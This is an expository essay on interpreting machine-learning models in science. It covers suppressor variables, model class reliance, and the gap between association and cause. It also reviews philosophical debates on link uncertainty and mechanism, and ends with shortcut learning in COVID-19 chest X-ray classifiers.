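In the example, most of the uncertainty came from the model error. The intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range. Freiesleben and colleagues warn that they drew their samples from the same small dataset, which can make the variance look smaller than it is.

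The variance also can't reveal an error that every retrained network makes. Suppose the true average jumps sharply at a Portuguese grade of 10, but the training procedure always produces a smooth curve. All the networks would then give nearly the same wrong answer, so the interval would be narrow. The combined interval is valid only if the answers are unbiased, meaning right on average over training sets.

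In the early version of the paper, Freiesleben and colleagues derived this from the assumption that the learning algorithm finds the best predictor on average. They called this assumption strong and untestable, and we could test it directly only if we already had the best predictor. In the published version, they require unbiased answers and refer to statistical methods for removing bias. They note that the settings that give the best predictions overall may not give the best answer to a narrower question. A low error on test data therefore does not guarantee that the interval is right.

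### Features that help a model but are unrelated to the outcome

Even a perfect model can rely heavily on a feature that has no association with the outcome. Let z be the quantity to predict and d a disturbance independent of z, both with the same distribution, mean 0 and variance 1. As in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), the model has two features, x1 = z + d and x2 = d.

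| Features available | Best prediction of z | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | x1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 |

By itself, x2 does not help predict z. But x1 is a noisy measurement of z, and x2 lets the model subtract the noise. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can still use age to judge whether a patient's blood pressure is unusual. Lighting could be a suppressor variable in photographs.

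Most of the scores in earlier sections give x2 credit. Permuting it raises the error by 2, and refitting the model without it raises the error by 0.5. Its average contribution to accuracy over the two orders in which the features can be added is 0.25. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values, permutation importance, gradients, integrated gradients and LIME among the methods that credit suppressors, although for Shapley values this can depend on how the program fills in missing features. Deletion tests don't expose the problem, because removing x2 makes the predictions worse. Using a simple model doesn't avoid the problem either, since the best model here is linear and gives x2 as large a weight as x1, with the opposite sign.

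*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues consider this a necessary condition for using attributions in scientific discovery and in many audits. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, the weight doesn't show whether the attribute helps predict job performance or whether the model needs it to remove the attribute's influence from another feature.

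"x2 matters to the model" is a true high-level fact, and the scores that support it aren't wrong, but it doesn't imply that x2 is associated with z. An analyst who starts by asking what can be learned about z from x2 avoids this mistake. By the identity for groups, the answer is the average of x1 − x2 among cases with a given x2. That average is 0 for every value of x2, so there is no association. With marginal replacement, she would instead average x1 over all cases, get −x2, and wrongly report a strong negative association.

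The conditional importance of x2 isn't 0, which is also correct. Suppose we know that x1 is 2. If x2 is 2, z must be 0, and if x2 is 0, z must be 2. So x2 carries information about z once we know x1. A scientist therefore has to say whether she means that a feature is associated with the outcome on its own or given the other features.

Haufe and colleagues favour methods that relate the model to each feature separately. These methods give suppressors no credit, but they can miss features that are informative only together. If an outcome occurs exactly when two coins land on different sides, knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it. Measuring the association of a whole group solves this problem. The group of both coins is associated with the outcome, and so is the group of x1 and x2. However, the group result doesn't show whether each member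 is associated with the outcome, so a scientist can't conclude from it that age is related to the disease.

### Equally accurate models that rely on different groups

The best predictor is unique for all the cases that can actually occur, but different trained models can perform similarly, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect their curves to differ. In 2019, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed model class reliance, which measures how much such models can differ in their reliance on a group of features. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear ones, and a maximum error. She measures reliance by permuting the group, and finds the lowest and highest values among all models in the class that stay within that error. If the lowest value is clearly above zero, no model in the class can be that accurate without using the group, whereas if the range includes zero, at least one model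 can reach that accuracy without it.

The hospital's formula, for example, could replace max(a1, a2) with either blood test, or with any mixture w·a1 + (1 − w)·a2 where w is between 0 and 1, without changing any real patient's score. Permuting the first test then raises the squared error by 21.25 × w², so reliance on that test ranges from 0 to 21.25 across these formulas. A scientist who analysed only one of them could report any number in that range. If she permutes both tests together, the error rises by 21.25 for every formula. The range for a group can therefore be much narrower than the range for its members.

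These formulas differ only on patients who don't exist, but equally accurate models can also disagree about real cases. Suppose the outcome is u + v, where u and v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. One model outputs u and another outputs v. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but they use entirely different features. Among all models of the form a·u + b·v with an error of at most 1, the rise in error from permuting u ranges from 0 to 4. If we accept only models with an error of at most 0.04, the rise ranges from 1.6 to 2.4, so every accepted model uses u.

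The more accurate two models are, the less their predictions can differ. Under squared error, a model's error exceeds the lowest possible error by the model's average squared distance from the best predictor. If two models each exceed the lowest error by no more than ε, the average squared difference between their predictions is at most 4ε. The same bound applies to the curves that an analyst calculates by averaging these predictions over real cases.

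Scientists rarely know the lowest possible error. The features don't completely determine a pupil's mathematics grade, so even the best predictor would make some error. If this lowest error were 8.5, two networks with errors of 8.9 could differ by no more than about 1.3 points in a typical prediction. If it were 4, they could differ by as much as 4.4 points, so they could easily rely on different groups of features.

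Retraining on resampled data, as in the combined interval, reveals some of this variation, but only among the models that one training procedure tends to find. A procedure that always gives all the weight to the first of two duplicate tests would produce very stable results, and the analyst might never notice that a model using the second test would do just as well.

### Why an association is not yet a cause

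Even a perfect estimate of E[Y | X_G] doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the features in the group. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three questions about the pupils: how strongly language and mathematics grades are associated, whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve pupils' mathematics, and whether a particular pupil would have done better in mathematics if she had received such tutoring as a child. Ordinary training data record only what happened, and a model that predicts outcomes from them represents only associations.

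A small example shows why more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Suppose patients with inflammation stay in hospital for 6 days on average and other patients for 1 day. Half of all patients have a referral, and inflammation affects 80% of them but only 20% of the others. Among patients with inflammation, and among those without it, the referral makes no difference to the length of stay. The best predictor therefore outputs 6 or 1 and doesn't use the referral. But referred patients stay for 5 days on average and others for 2, so referrals are associated with a stay 3 days longer.

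If doctors refer patients because of inflammation, stopping referrals would not shorten anyone's stay. But if patients catch the inflammation at the specialist clinic, and nothing else links the two, each referral adds 3 days on average. Both accounts imply the same data, the same best predictor and the same score for every feature group, so nobody can choose between them by analysing the model.

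To get from association to cause, an analyst has to add assumptions about how the data arose. The best known is Pearl's backdoor criterion. It requires that the remaining features R include no effects of the group, and that they account for every other route by which the group and the outcome could be associated, such as a common cause. In that case,

E[Y | do(X_G = x)] = average of m(x, R) over all cases

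where "do" means that someone sets the group to x instead of merely observing it. In the first account of the referrals, inflammation is a common cause. Averaging over all patients gives 3.5 days with a referral and 3.5 without, so the effect is 0, which is correct. In the second account, inflammation is an effect of the referral. The criterion fails, and the same calculation would wrongly give 0 instead of 3.

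The formula uses marginal replacement, which gave wrong answers about association but is correct here because an intervention on the group would leave the other features unchanged. The model still has to be accurate for the new combinations, which is doubtful if the data contain few similar cases. The analyst also can't include every available feature in R. In the suppressor example, d affects x1, so treating x1 as one of the remaining features violates the criterion. The calculation then gives −x2, although changing d would have no effect on z.

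Freiesleben and colleagues mention other situations in which analysing a model can reveal causes. One is when the features cause the outcome and are causally independent of one another. Another is when the training data include experiments in which someone changed the features, and the training method uses those experiments. Without experiments, the necessary assumptions are strong and untestable.

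Causal knowledge can also correct attributions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if the patient has diabetes + noise

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they eat. For a patient with a glucose value of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99% if she ate 20 units of carbohydrates at breakfast, but below 0.1% if she ate 100, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Carbohydrate intake is a suppressor here, and its Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

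To avoid this, Martin and Haufe calculate what each feature adds when someone has set the others by intervention. If a doctor could set a patient's glucose directly, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate would reveal nothing about diabetes. Carbohydrates therefore get an attribution of 0. Glucose keeps its attribution, including the part it gets for being more informative once we know what the patient ate.

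They also tried the method on measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known, with one of them, PKA, as the outcome. Ordinary Shapley values gave another protein, PKC, a mixed or even negative relevance. With the new method, PKC's relevance was slightly positive, as it is when PKC is the only feature. One would expect this if the ordinary values were distorted, although nobody knows the correct attributions for these data.

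The method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and assumes there are no hidden common causes. An algorithm can sometimes infer the graph from data, as in Martin and Haufe's 3,000 simulated linear systems, but constructing it generally requires expert knowledge. Their corrected attributions still measure how informative a feature is, not the effect of changing it. In the simulation, diabetes raises glucose, not the reverse, so glucose's high attribution is correct, but lowering glucose would not change the diabetes.

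## Whether high-level facts are enough to understand a phenomenon

Suppose a skin classifier is accurate and an analyst has shown that it relies on uneven colour in the mole, but nobody can follow its calculations. Philosophers disagree about whether a dermatologist could use the classifier to understand melanoma, and what else she would need to know.

Understanding a model is different from using it to understand something else. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, cite the philosophers Michael Strevens and Henk de Regt, who hold that people must understand a theory before they can use it to understand a phenomenon. If the same is true of models, opaque networks are poor tools for science, however well they predict. Sullivan argues that people can understand a phenomenon with a model whose workings they largely don't know.

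### Schelling's coins

Her main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling wanted to know whether a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. He placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest empty square, and he continued until no coin had to move. By then the two types had separated, even though a coin could stay where it was with only 30% of its neighbours of its own type.

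If the coins represent people and the empty squares represent vacant houses, the board provides a how-possibly explanation, an account of how something could come about. A how-actually explanation, an account of how it does come about, would require showing that a real city's residents move for this reason. Social scientists tested the idea only many years later, and found limited evidence that such preferences are one of the actual causes. If they had found that institutional racism caused all segregation, the board would not explain segregation in any real city, even though the coins would still separate.

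Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target phenomenon. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) interprets this as difficulty in establishing an opaque model's external validity, or whether its results hold outside the model. The social scientists reduced the link uncertainty by studying where people choose to live, since studying the board more closely would not have helped.

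Sullivan argues that the board is still needed even with this evidence, because it shows why a population with these preferences is likely to separate, which a survey of preferences does not.

### How much of a model can stay hidden

Sullivan calls a part of a model an implementation black box if the model's users don't know, or can't make sense of, how that part works. These black boxes can occur at several levels, but she does not claim that everything about a model can stay hidden.

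At a low level, a climate scientist may not know how her software calculates factorials, but this is harmless. Similarly, Schelling's explanation doesn't depend on the programming language, or on whether the coins are on a computer or a Go board. At a middle level, nobody knows in advance the order in which the coins will move. This is also harmless, because the explanation depends on the pattern that emerges and not on where any particular coin went.

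At the highest level, people know only a model's inputs and outputs. If all we knew about Schelling's program was that mixed boards go in and clustered boards come out, we could not use it to explain segregation. But the internal details do not always matter to people with the right background knowledge. For example, someone who knows what a factorial is can use a program that calculates factorials without knowing how it works.

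Sullivan therefore has to show that neural networks are not sealed at the highest level. She points out that their developers choose the architecture and training procedure, and test the result on new cases. Developers can also use indirect methods, such as saliency maps, to check whether a network relies on sensible features. These methods can reveal that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan accepts that saliency maps are approximate, but thinks they provide enough high-level knowledge.

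If she is right, facts about which groups of features drove an output can be all a scientist needs to know about the inside of a network. Any remaining obstacle to understanding the phenomenon would concern how the network relates to the world.

### Three equally opaque models

To support this, Sullivan compares three networks that are about equally hard to follow.

Deep Patient predicts illness from medical records. Its developers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 medical problems, and reported a 15% gain in accuracy. They used a good deal of medical knowledge, for instance by leaving out HIV because behaviour plays a large part in it. But doctors still don't know why many of these illnesses develop, and the network seems to rely partly on earlier doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient offers how-possibly explanations and hypotheses. Clinical trials, long-term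 studies of patients or further statistical models could strengthen the link between the model and the illnesses.

The second network classifies photographs of moles, and its developers claimed in 2017 that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already decide which moles to biopsy mainly by their appearance, and extensive evidence supports this. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help a doctor understand and explain why a particular mole needs attention. Because the developers trained it mostly on photographs of white skin, that understanding doesn't extend to patients with darker skin.

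In 2018 Wang and Kosinski published a network that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of white Americans on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.83 for women. They presented it as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and face shape. But they noted that the network also tracked grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan adds that much of the existing evidence counts against the theory. So although the network may predict well, it can't help anyone understand the origins of sexual orientation.

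| Network | Outside evidence for the link | What Sullivan thinks it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Mole classifier | Extensive: doctors know that a mole's appearance is related to melanoma | Understanding of why a mole needs medical attention |
| Deep Patient | Partial: the causes of many of the illnesses are unknown | How-possibly explanations and hypotheses to test |
| Face classifier | Very weak: much of the evidence points the other way | No understanding of the origins of sexual orientation |

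The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because all three networks are opaque, so comparing them can't show that opacity is harmless. The questions also differ. The mole classifier does well on the question of which moles need a biopsy, but it would do badly on what causes melanoma, which is closer to what Wang and Kosinski asked about sexual orientation.

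A scientist also needs some high-level facts about a model to tell which outside evidence is relevant. The doctors' evidence about moles supports the link only if the classifier relies on the mole. It is irrelevant if the classifier relies on a ruler, as a commercial classifier partly did in the experiment by Winkler and colleagues. Similarly, the finding that the face classifier tracked grooming undermined its link to hormones.

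### What Räz and Beisbart dispute

The philosophers Räz and Beisbart agree with Sullivan that a model needs a suitable link to the phenomenon, but they reject Sullivan's claim that we don't need to understand networks better than we do now.

They argue first that networks are unlike programs for factorials. A short rule gives the factorial of any whole number, but no such rule tells us which digit a handwritten image shows. There are 2^784, or about 10^236, possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the standard dataset has labels for 70,000. We can learn what function a trained network computes only by running it on one image after another. Schelling's board also differs from a network, because he chose its rules himself and they are easy to understand as people moving when they are in a small minority.

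This criticism of the analogy is fair, because Sullivan's factorial program is harmless only when its user knows exactly what it calculates, and nobody knows that about a large network. But a scientist may not need to know the whole function. She could establish that changing both of a patient's blood tests lowers the hospital's score by 7 without knowing the rest of the formula. Whether a few such facts are enough depends on the question she is asking.

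Räz and Beisbart also doubt that saliency maps can supply the facts. A gradient map describes how a network responds to tiny changes in one image, and the network may behave quite differently on a similar image. A general conclusion could require a huge number of maps, and some popular mapping methods had failed randomization checks. A map that looks right doesn't prove that the network is sound, though a map may reveal a fault.

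These points apply to saliency maps more than to high-level facts in general. When researchers add rulers to 130 photographs and record the outputs, they learn how the classifier treats a population of moles without needing a map. But someone has to think of testing rulers first. Sullivan's claim that researchers already know enough about their networks is true only where they have done such experiments.

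A further objection is that nobody has a complete theory of why large networks trained on correctly labelled images do well on new ones. The same kind of network can also memorise images with shuffled labels, and it then learns nothing that helps with new images. Räz and Beisbart argue that if we don't know why a network predicts well, it may do so for the wrong reasons, and then it can't give us a how-actually explanation. They suggest that mathematical limits on a network's error would make us more confident that it doesn't rely on accidental features.

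Such limits probably would not help much with this problem. They usually assume that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. If rulers accompany melanomas throughout that source, a network could rely on rulers and still stay within the limit. Directly testing what the network relies on would address the problem better. Räz and Beisbart themselves allow that we might understand why a particular network performs well without a general theory.

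Räz and Beisbart's most important objection is that "understanding" can mean different things. Objectual understanding is a grasp of some subject, including connections between its parts, and these connections may be merely statistical. Explanatory understanding means knowing why something is so, and requires something close to a correct explanation. Räz and Beisbart grant that networks we don't understand can provide some objectual understanding, but they find this a rather weak claim. They deny that such networks can provide explanatory understanding.

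Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. Räz and Beisbart answer that this concerns prediction and doesn't describe even a possible cause of schizophrenia. They seem right, because a how-possibly explanation of the disease would have to propose a process that could produce it, as Schelling's rule describes a process that could segregate a city.

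### Sullivan's later position

Sullivan (2022), in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, answers two other critics, Tamir and Shech, and clarifies which details of a model can stay hidden. She imagines a program that draws a map of New York's subway. The map is useful only if its stations connect as the real ones do, but its readers don't need to know how the program found the connections. Which details matter depends on what someone wants to understand. She agrees that the features a network relies on matter more than its programming language, because the features help to determine how to reduce link uncertainty.

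Tamir and Shech proposed that machine-learning models help us understand relationships between features in the data, and that we shouldn't expect causal explanations from them. Sullivan replies that scientists use those relationships to understand the world. But she also says the models don't provide causal support themselves, and instead suggest causal hypotheses that further research must justify.

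In *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (2022), Sullivan discusses a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Its developers hoped hospitals could use it to decide who could safely recover at home. A simpler model, trained on the same data, gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. These patients did die less often, but this was because hospitals put them straight into intensive care. Researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they didn't put the network into practice.

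Knowing that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and how hospitals treat asthma, was enough to find this problem without examining the network's weights. In that respect the case supports Sullivan. It also supports Räz and Beisbart, who argue that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are not independent, since learning about one often reduces the other. The link between this network and the risk of recovering at home looked much stronger before anyone knew what a model trained on these data relied on.

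In other work, Sullivan compares networks with highly idealised scientific models such as Schelling's. Oh and Jin report her view that a network can be useful without resembling its target, provided people have a way to translate facts about the network into claims about the target. On this view, a scientist first uses an interpretability method to find which features contributed most to a decision, then makes a more cautious claim about the world. For example, if certain pigmentation led a network to classify a mole as a melanoma, the scientist infers that such pigmentation may be a sign of melanoma. Similarly, the coins in Schelling's model always separate, but a scientist infers only that a city whose residents have the modelled preferences is susceptible to segregation.

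The methods in the earlier sections can help only with the first step. If the network had relied on a ruler, the same translation would yield "a ruler may be a sign of melanoma", and a reader would need to know dermatologists' habits to see what is wrong with that.

### Plenty of evidence but no mechanism

Boge and Mosig object that even a very good link may not be enough. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, so it is closely linked to a large amount of high-quality evidence. But its predictions don't explain why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig quote the science writer Philip Ball's remark that the algorithm "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it".

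Boge and Mosig nevertheless disagree with Räz and Beisbart about the remedy. They think scientists need to know what a network has learned, and can often find this out without knowing how the network works. In one pair of studies, particle physicists trained networks to distinguish signals from background events. Adding physical quantities calculated from known laws hardly improved the results, but statistically removing the information about such quantities from the data ruined them. The networks had therefore extracted that information from the data, though the experiments didn't show how they stored or used it. That the networks extracted it is a high-level fact about a group of physical quantities, and Boge and Mosig think scientists need facts of this kind.

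Scientists then have to combine the high-level fact with what they already know. For example, AlphaFold2 gives a confidence score for each part of a protein. Researchers interpreted low scores as a sign that the part is flexible, and compared the scores with simulations of how proteins move. The simulations provided explanatory information that the scores lacked.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks that Sullivan has named the wrong obstacle to understanding. Jensen regards machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe how measurable quantities depend on each other without giving the mechanism. In her view, such models rest on plenty of evidence, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies. She calls this mechanism uncertainty. She also argues that Sullivan overstates how much these models explain.

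This dispute is partly about words, since evidence about causes counts as evidence for the link in Sullivan's sense. But Jensen's distinction is useful because, if we say only that the link is uncertain, a reader can't tell whether the association or the causal claim lacks support. Freiesleben and colleagues, for example, had good evidence that pupils' language and mathematics grades are associated, but their data couldn't show whether better language skills improve mathematics.

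Whether the lack of a mechanism matters also depends on the goal. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses models in cancer genomics, which tend to perform better with more features. But adding features makes the models larger, and their components become harder to match to the parts of a biological mechanism. The paper argues that this hinders explaining the biology, but not classifying.

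In some fields, scientists already have a mechanism from a source other than the machine-learning model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes the philosopher Meskhidze's argument about cosmologists who use machine learning alongside N-body simulations, which calculate how large numbers of masses move under their mutual gravity. Meskhidze holds that the machine-learning models provide understanding in this case because that understanding is grounded in simulations that scientists can follow.

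### Two checks that leave out the mechanism

Oh and Jin consider the best case for a scientist, in which the model predicts well and the explanation of the model is faithful. They argue that even together, these two facts don't justify a claim about the phenomenon's structure, by which they mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation.

A scientist tests whether a trained model is reliable by comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and whether an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison involves the process that produces the outcomes, so better results on both tests would not show whether the model works the way that process does.

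McCormick (2026), in *Position*, reaches a similar conclusion from statistics. When data contain many indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same observed relationships, so accurate predictions and a coherent explanation are not enough to show that anyone has found the mechanism.

Oh and Jin support their argument with three cases, each more favourable to the model than the one before.

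#### A confound that fails elsewhere

Suppose an accurate classifier relies on rulers because most of the melanoma photographs in its dataset come from clinics that use them. A faithful explanation would list both the ruler and the mole's colour, without showing that only the colour is a symptom and the ruler is an accident of the dataset. The problem would become visible when the classifier did worse at a clinic with different habits. In a real example from Oh and Jin, a set of networks for chest X-rays lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

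#### A confound that holds wherever anyone can test

Suppose radiographers at every hospital tend to position sick patients differently from healthy ones. One network bases its output on signs of disease in the X-ray, and another on the patient's position.

| Patient | Output of the network that uses disease | Output of the network that uses position | Found in hospital data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick | Yes |
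| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy | Yes |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy | No |
| Healthy, in the usual position for sick patients | Healthy | Sick | No |

The networks give different outputs only for kinds of patient that don't appear in the data, so their test results are identical. Data from another hospital would help only if its radiographers positioned patients differently, and in this case none do. To tell the networks apart, someone has to produce an X-ray of a kind missing from the data. An analyst could edit an X-ray to add signs of disease without changing the patient's position, or a ward could put every patient in the same position. Both require knowledge of the phenomenon, either what the disease looks like or what makes the position vary.

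A faithful explanation would show that one network relies on the patient's position and the other on the lungs, a difference that test results don't reveal. A radiologist would then see at once which network had a problem. So combining an accurate model with a faithful explanation and ordinary medical knowledge can sometimes solve the problem. Oh and Jin's argument is most worrying when a network relies on something that no expert recognises, which is also when a scientist would most hope for a discovery.

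#### A perfect predictor with a different mechanism

Finally, suppose two networks give the right score for every possible patient and rely on no confound. Suppose also that the patients' real risk arises as the hospital's formula describes, with inflammation first raising the risk and a referral then adding to it. One network follows the same steps, like model A in the section on internal features. The other, like model B, starts from a partial score that ignores the first test.

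A faithful account of the internal steps would match the patients' real risk for the first network but not for the second. A scientist who happened to have the first would believe something true, but if she had been given the second, she would have believed something false, with equally accurate predictions and an equally faithful explanation. Oh and Jin conclude that her belief is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge.

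This case is a stronger objection to claims about internal steps than to claims about groups of inputs. Changing both blood tests from positive to negative lowers a referred patient's score by 7 in both networks, and therefore also in f, since both networks agree with f on every input.

However, if f records only associations, the 7 points are a difference between two kinds of patient, not an effect of changing the tests. A positive blood test is a sign of inflammation, and altering the laboratory's result would not make anyone healthier. So for a claim about feature groups, the scientist still needs a premise from outside the model about the causal relations among the inputs and outcomes. The network's internal steps don't have to resemble anything in the patient.

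### Does successful prediction count for nothing?

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024) defend a more optimistic view in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* The no miracles argument, from the philosophy of science, is that the approximate truth of scientific theories best explains science's success in prediction. Rowbottom and colleagues argue that a version of it applies to systems such as AlphaFold2, whose success suggests that they accurately represent critical aspects of what they model.

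The argument's strength depends on which other explanations of the model's success remain. A confound that holds at every hospital would also explain why a network predicts well. So would the fact that a model with very low error must approximate the average outcome for given features, even if it represents no causes. Fewer alternatives would remain if the model also predicted the results of experiments in which researchers had deliberately broken the usual correlations. The argument is also easier to accept if the "critical aspects" can be statistical associations, because then it doesn't conflict with Oh and Jin's argument.

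### Three replies to Oh and Jin

One reply comes from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Oh and Jin attribute a version for machine learning to the philosopher Juan Durán. On this view, a doctor can have good reason to believe a well-tested classifier's diagnosis even if nobody can explain how the classifier reached it. Oh and Jin agree, but only for predictions. A record of correct diagnoses is evidence about the next diagnosis but doesn't test any claim about mechanism.

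A reliabilist could extend the idea. Suppose scientists had inferred a hundred mechanisms from networks and their explanations, and later experiments had confirmed ninety of them. That record would be some reason to believe the next such inference in the same field. But it would come from the experiments, so it is the kind of outside evidence Oh and Jin ask for.

Another reply is to build knowledge of causes into the model. If the developers allow only models that calculate inflammation first and then add the effect of a referral, a faithful explanation will describe those steps. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) argues that ordinary networks don't meet the conditions for representing a phenomenon scientifically, but that architectural constraints drawn from theory can help them do so. Oh and Jin accept that a constrained model can yield true claims about the world.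 But they point out that the constraint is itself a claim about the phenomenon, so the developers assumed the structure rather than discovering it. The same applies if someone removes a known confound from the training data.

They add that a constraint fixes the steps but not how the model carries out each one, so the details inside each step may still differ from the phenomenon. Preventing this would require specifying every detail by hand, which would leave nothing to discover.

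This answer is partly convincing. The assumption does need its own evidence, but a scientist can assume one thing and learn another. In the earlier example about length of stay, someone who assumes that inflammation leads doctors to refer patients can calculate from the best predictor that referrals have no effect on the stay. That result depends on the data as well as the assumption. A claim about one level of detail also doesn't usually need support at every lower level. A doctor can know that inflammation lengthens hospital stays without knowing its chemistry, much as Schelling's readers don't need to know how a program moves the coins.

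The remaining reply is to settle for using models to find hypotheses. Oh and Jin accept this aim but argue that even a hypothesis needs support from outside the model. A description of what the hospital's model relies on includes both the blood tests and the referral, and doesn't show which is part of the disease. To count as a serious candidate, a finding must fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems that scientists already understand, or be testable by experiment.

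Räz and Beisbart would add that suggesting hypotheses is a modest achievement, since even an inaccurate model can do it. That is true, but some hypotheses are much more useful than others. In the simulated leukaemia data described earlier, 40 of 1,000 genes affected the response to a drug. A ranking that puts many of those 40 near the top could save a laboratory a lot of work, even if it explains nothing about the drug.

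### What each side would accept as enough

All parties agree that models can point scientists towards hypotheses, and that accurate prediction alone is not enough for a how-actually explanation. They disagree about how well scientists must understand the network, and about how much scientists understand the phenomenon before they know the mechanism.

| Who | What would be enough to explain the phenomenon |
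|---|---|
| Sullivan | Evidence, by the standards of the field, that the causes or dependencies found with the model also operate in the phenomenon |
| Räz and Beisbart | Something close to a correct explanation, and an understanding of how and why the network reproduces the phenomenon |
| Boge and Mosig | A hypothesis that makes testable predictions and survives tests that count against its rivals |
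| Jensen | Knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies |
| Oh and Jin | Support from theory, from systems with known structure or from interventions; they leave open how much |

Boge and Mosig, who are the most specific about testing, use the history of scurvy to show why a correct finding without an explanation can fail in practice. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in an experiment that lemons cured the disease. The British navy later gave its sailors a daily ration of lemon juice, yet the remedy still failed at times for over a century. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper tubes and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all weakened the remedy. These failures made sense only after chemists identified vitamin C.

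To compare explanations, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a result E:

explanatory power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Here P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the result. The measure runs from −1, when the hypothesis would perfectly explain the absence of the result, to 1, when it perfectly explains the result. In a good test, one hypothesis explains a possible result well and its rival explains the absence of that result well.

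The two accounts of the hospital's referrals, which no analysis of the model could separate, illustrate this. Suppose a nurse tests ten newly referred patients before they visit the clinic. Each has an 80% chance of testing positive if inflammation leads to referrals, but only a 20% chance if patients catch it at the clinic.

Suppose both accounts were equally likely beforehand, and the result to be explained is that at least five of the ten patients test positive. The first account's explanatory power for this result is about 0.99, and the second's is about −0.94. If eight of the ten patients test positive, the first account becomes about 4,000 times as likely as the second. Ten blood tests taken at the right moment can therefore decide between the two accounts, which no further analysis of the model could do.

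How much evidence is enough also depends on how people will use the conclusion. Sullivan argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that how strong a link we demand should depend on how harmful a mistake would be. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that values shape the problem of opacity even when researchers' interests stay the same. A researcher could reasonably use the low predicted risk for asthma patients as a clue when choosing her next experiment, but a hospital that sent those patients home because of it would endanger their lives.

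## What happened when findings were tested outside the model

Oh and Jin observe that even with an accurate network and a faithful attribution, a scientist would normally read what others know about the feature and then run experiments before publishing a claim about mechanism. Researchers have followed up findings in this way for chest X-rays, knots, antibiotics and Alzheimer's disease. The outcomes range from a mathematical theorem to a possible blood marker that its developers have tried on 25 new people.

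### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks relied on. Their main dataset drew on 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital and 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites. Because the two groups came from different sources, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

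Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where radiologists look for the disease. They also frequently highlighted the edges of the image and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side. The maps came from an extension of integrated gradients. Attributions of that kind don't show how an output would respond to a change, so DeGrave and colleagues changed the images.

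The researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They also tested the shoulders, which tend to appear at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. The last column of the table follows from their published p-values.

| Change to the image | Change in the log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
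|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 patient, with the other patient's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Patient without COVID-19, with the other patient's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Patient without COVID-19, with the shoulders moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

An increase of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million, and a decrease of 5.63 divides them by about 280. These effects on individual images show that the networks respond strongly to markers and shoulders, but not how much of the networks' accuracy depends on them. Covering the markers in every test image and measuring the accuracy again would have shown how much depends on the markers.

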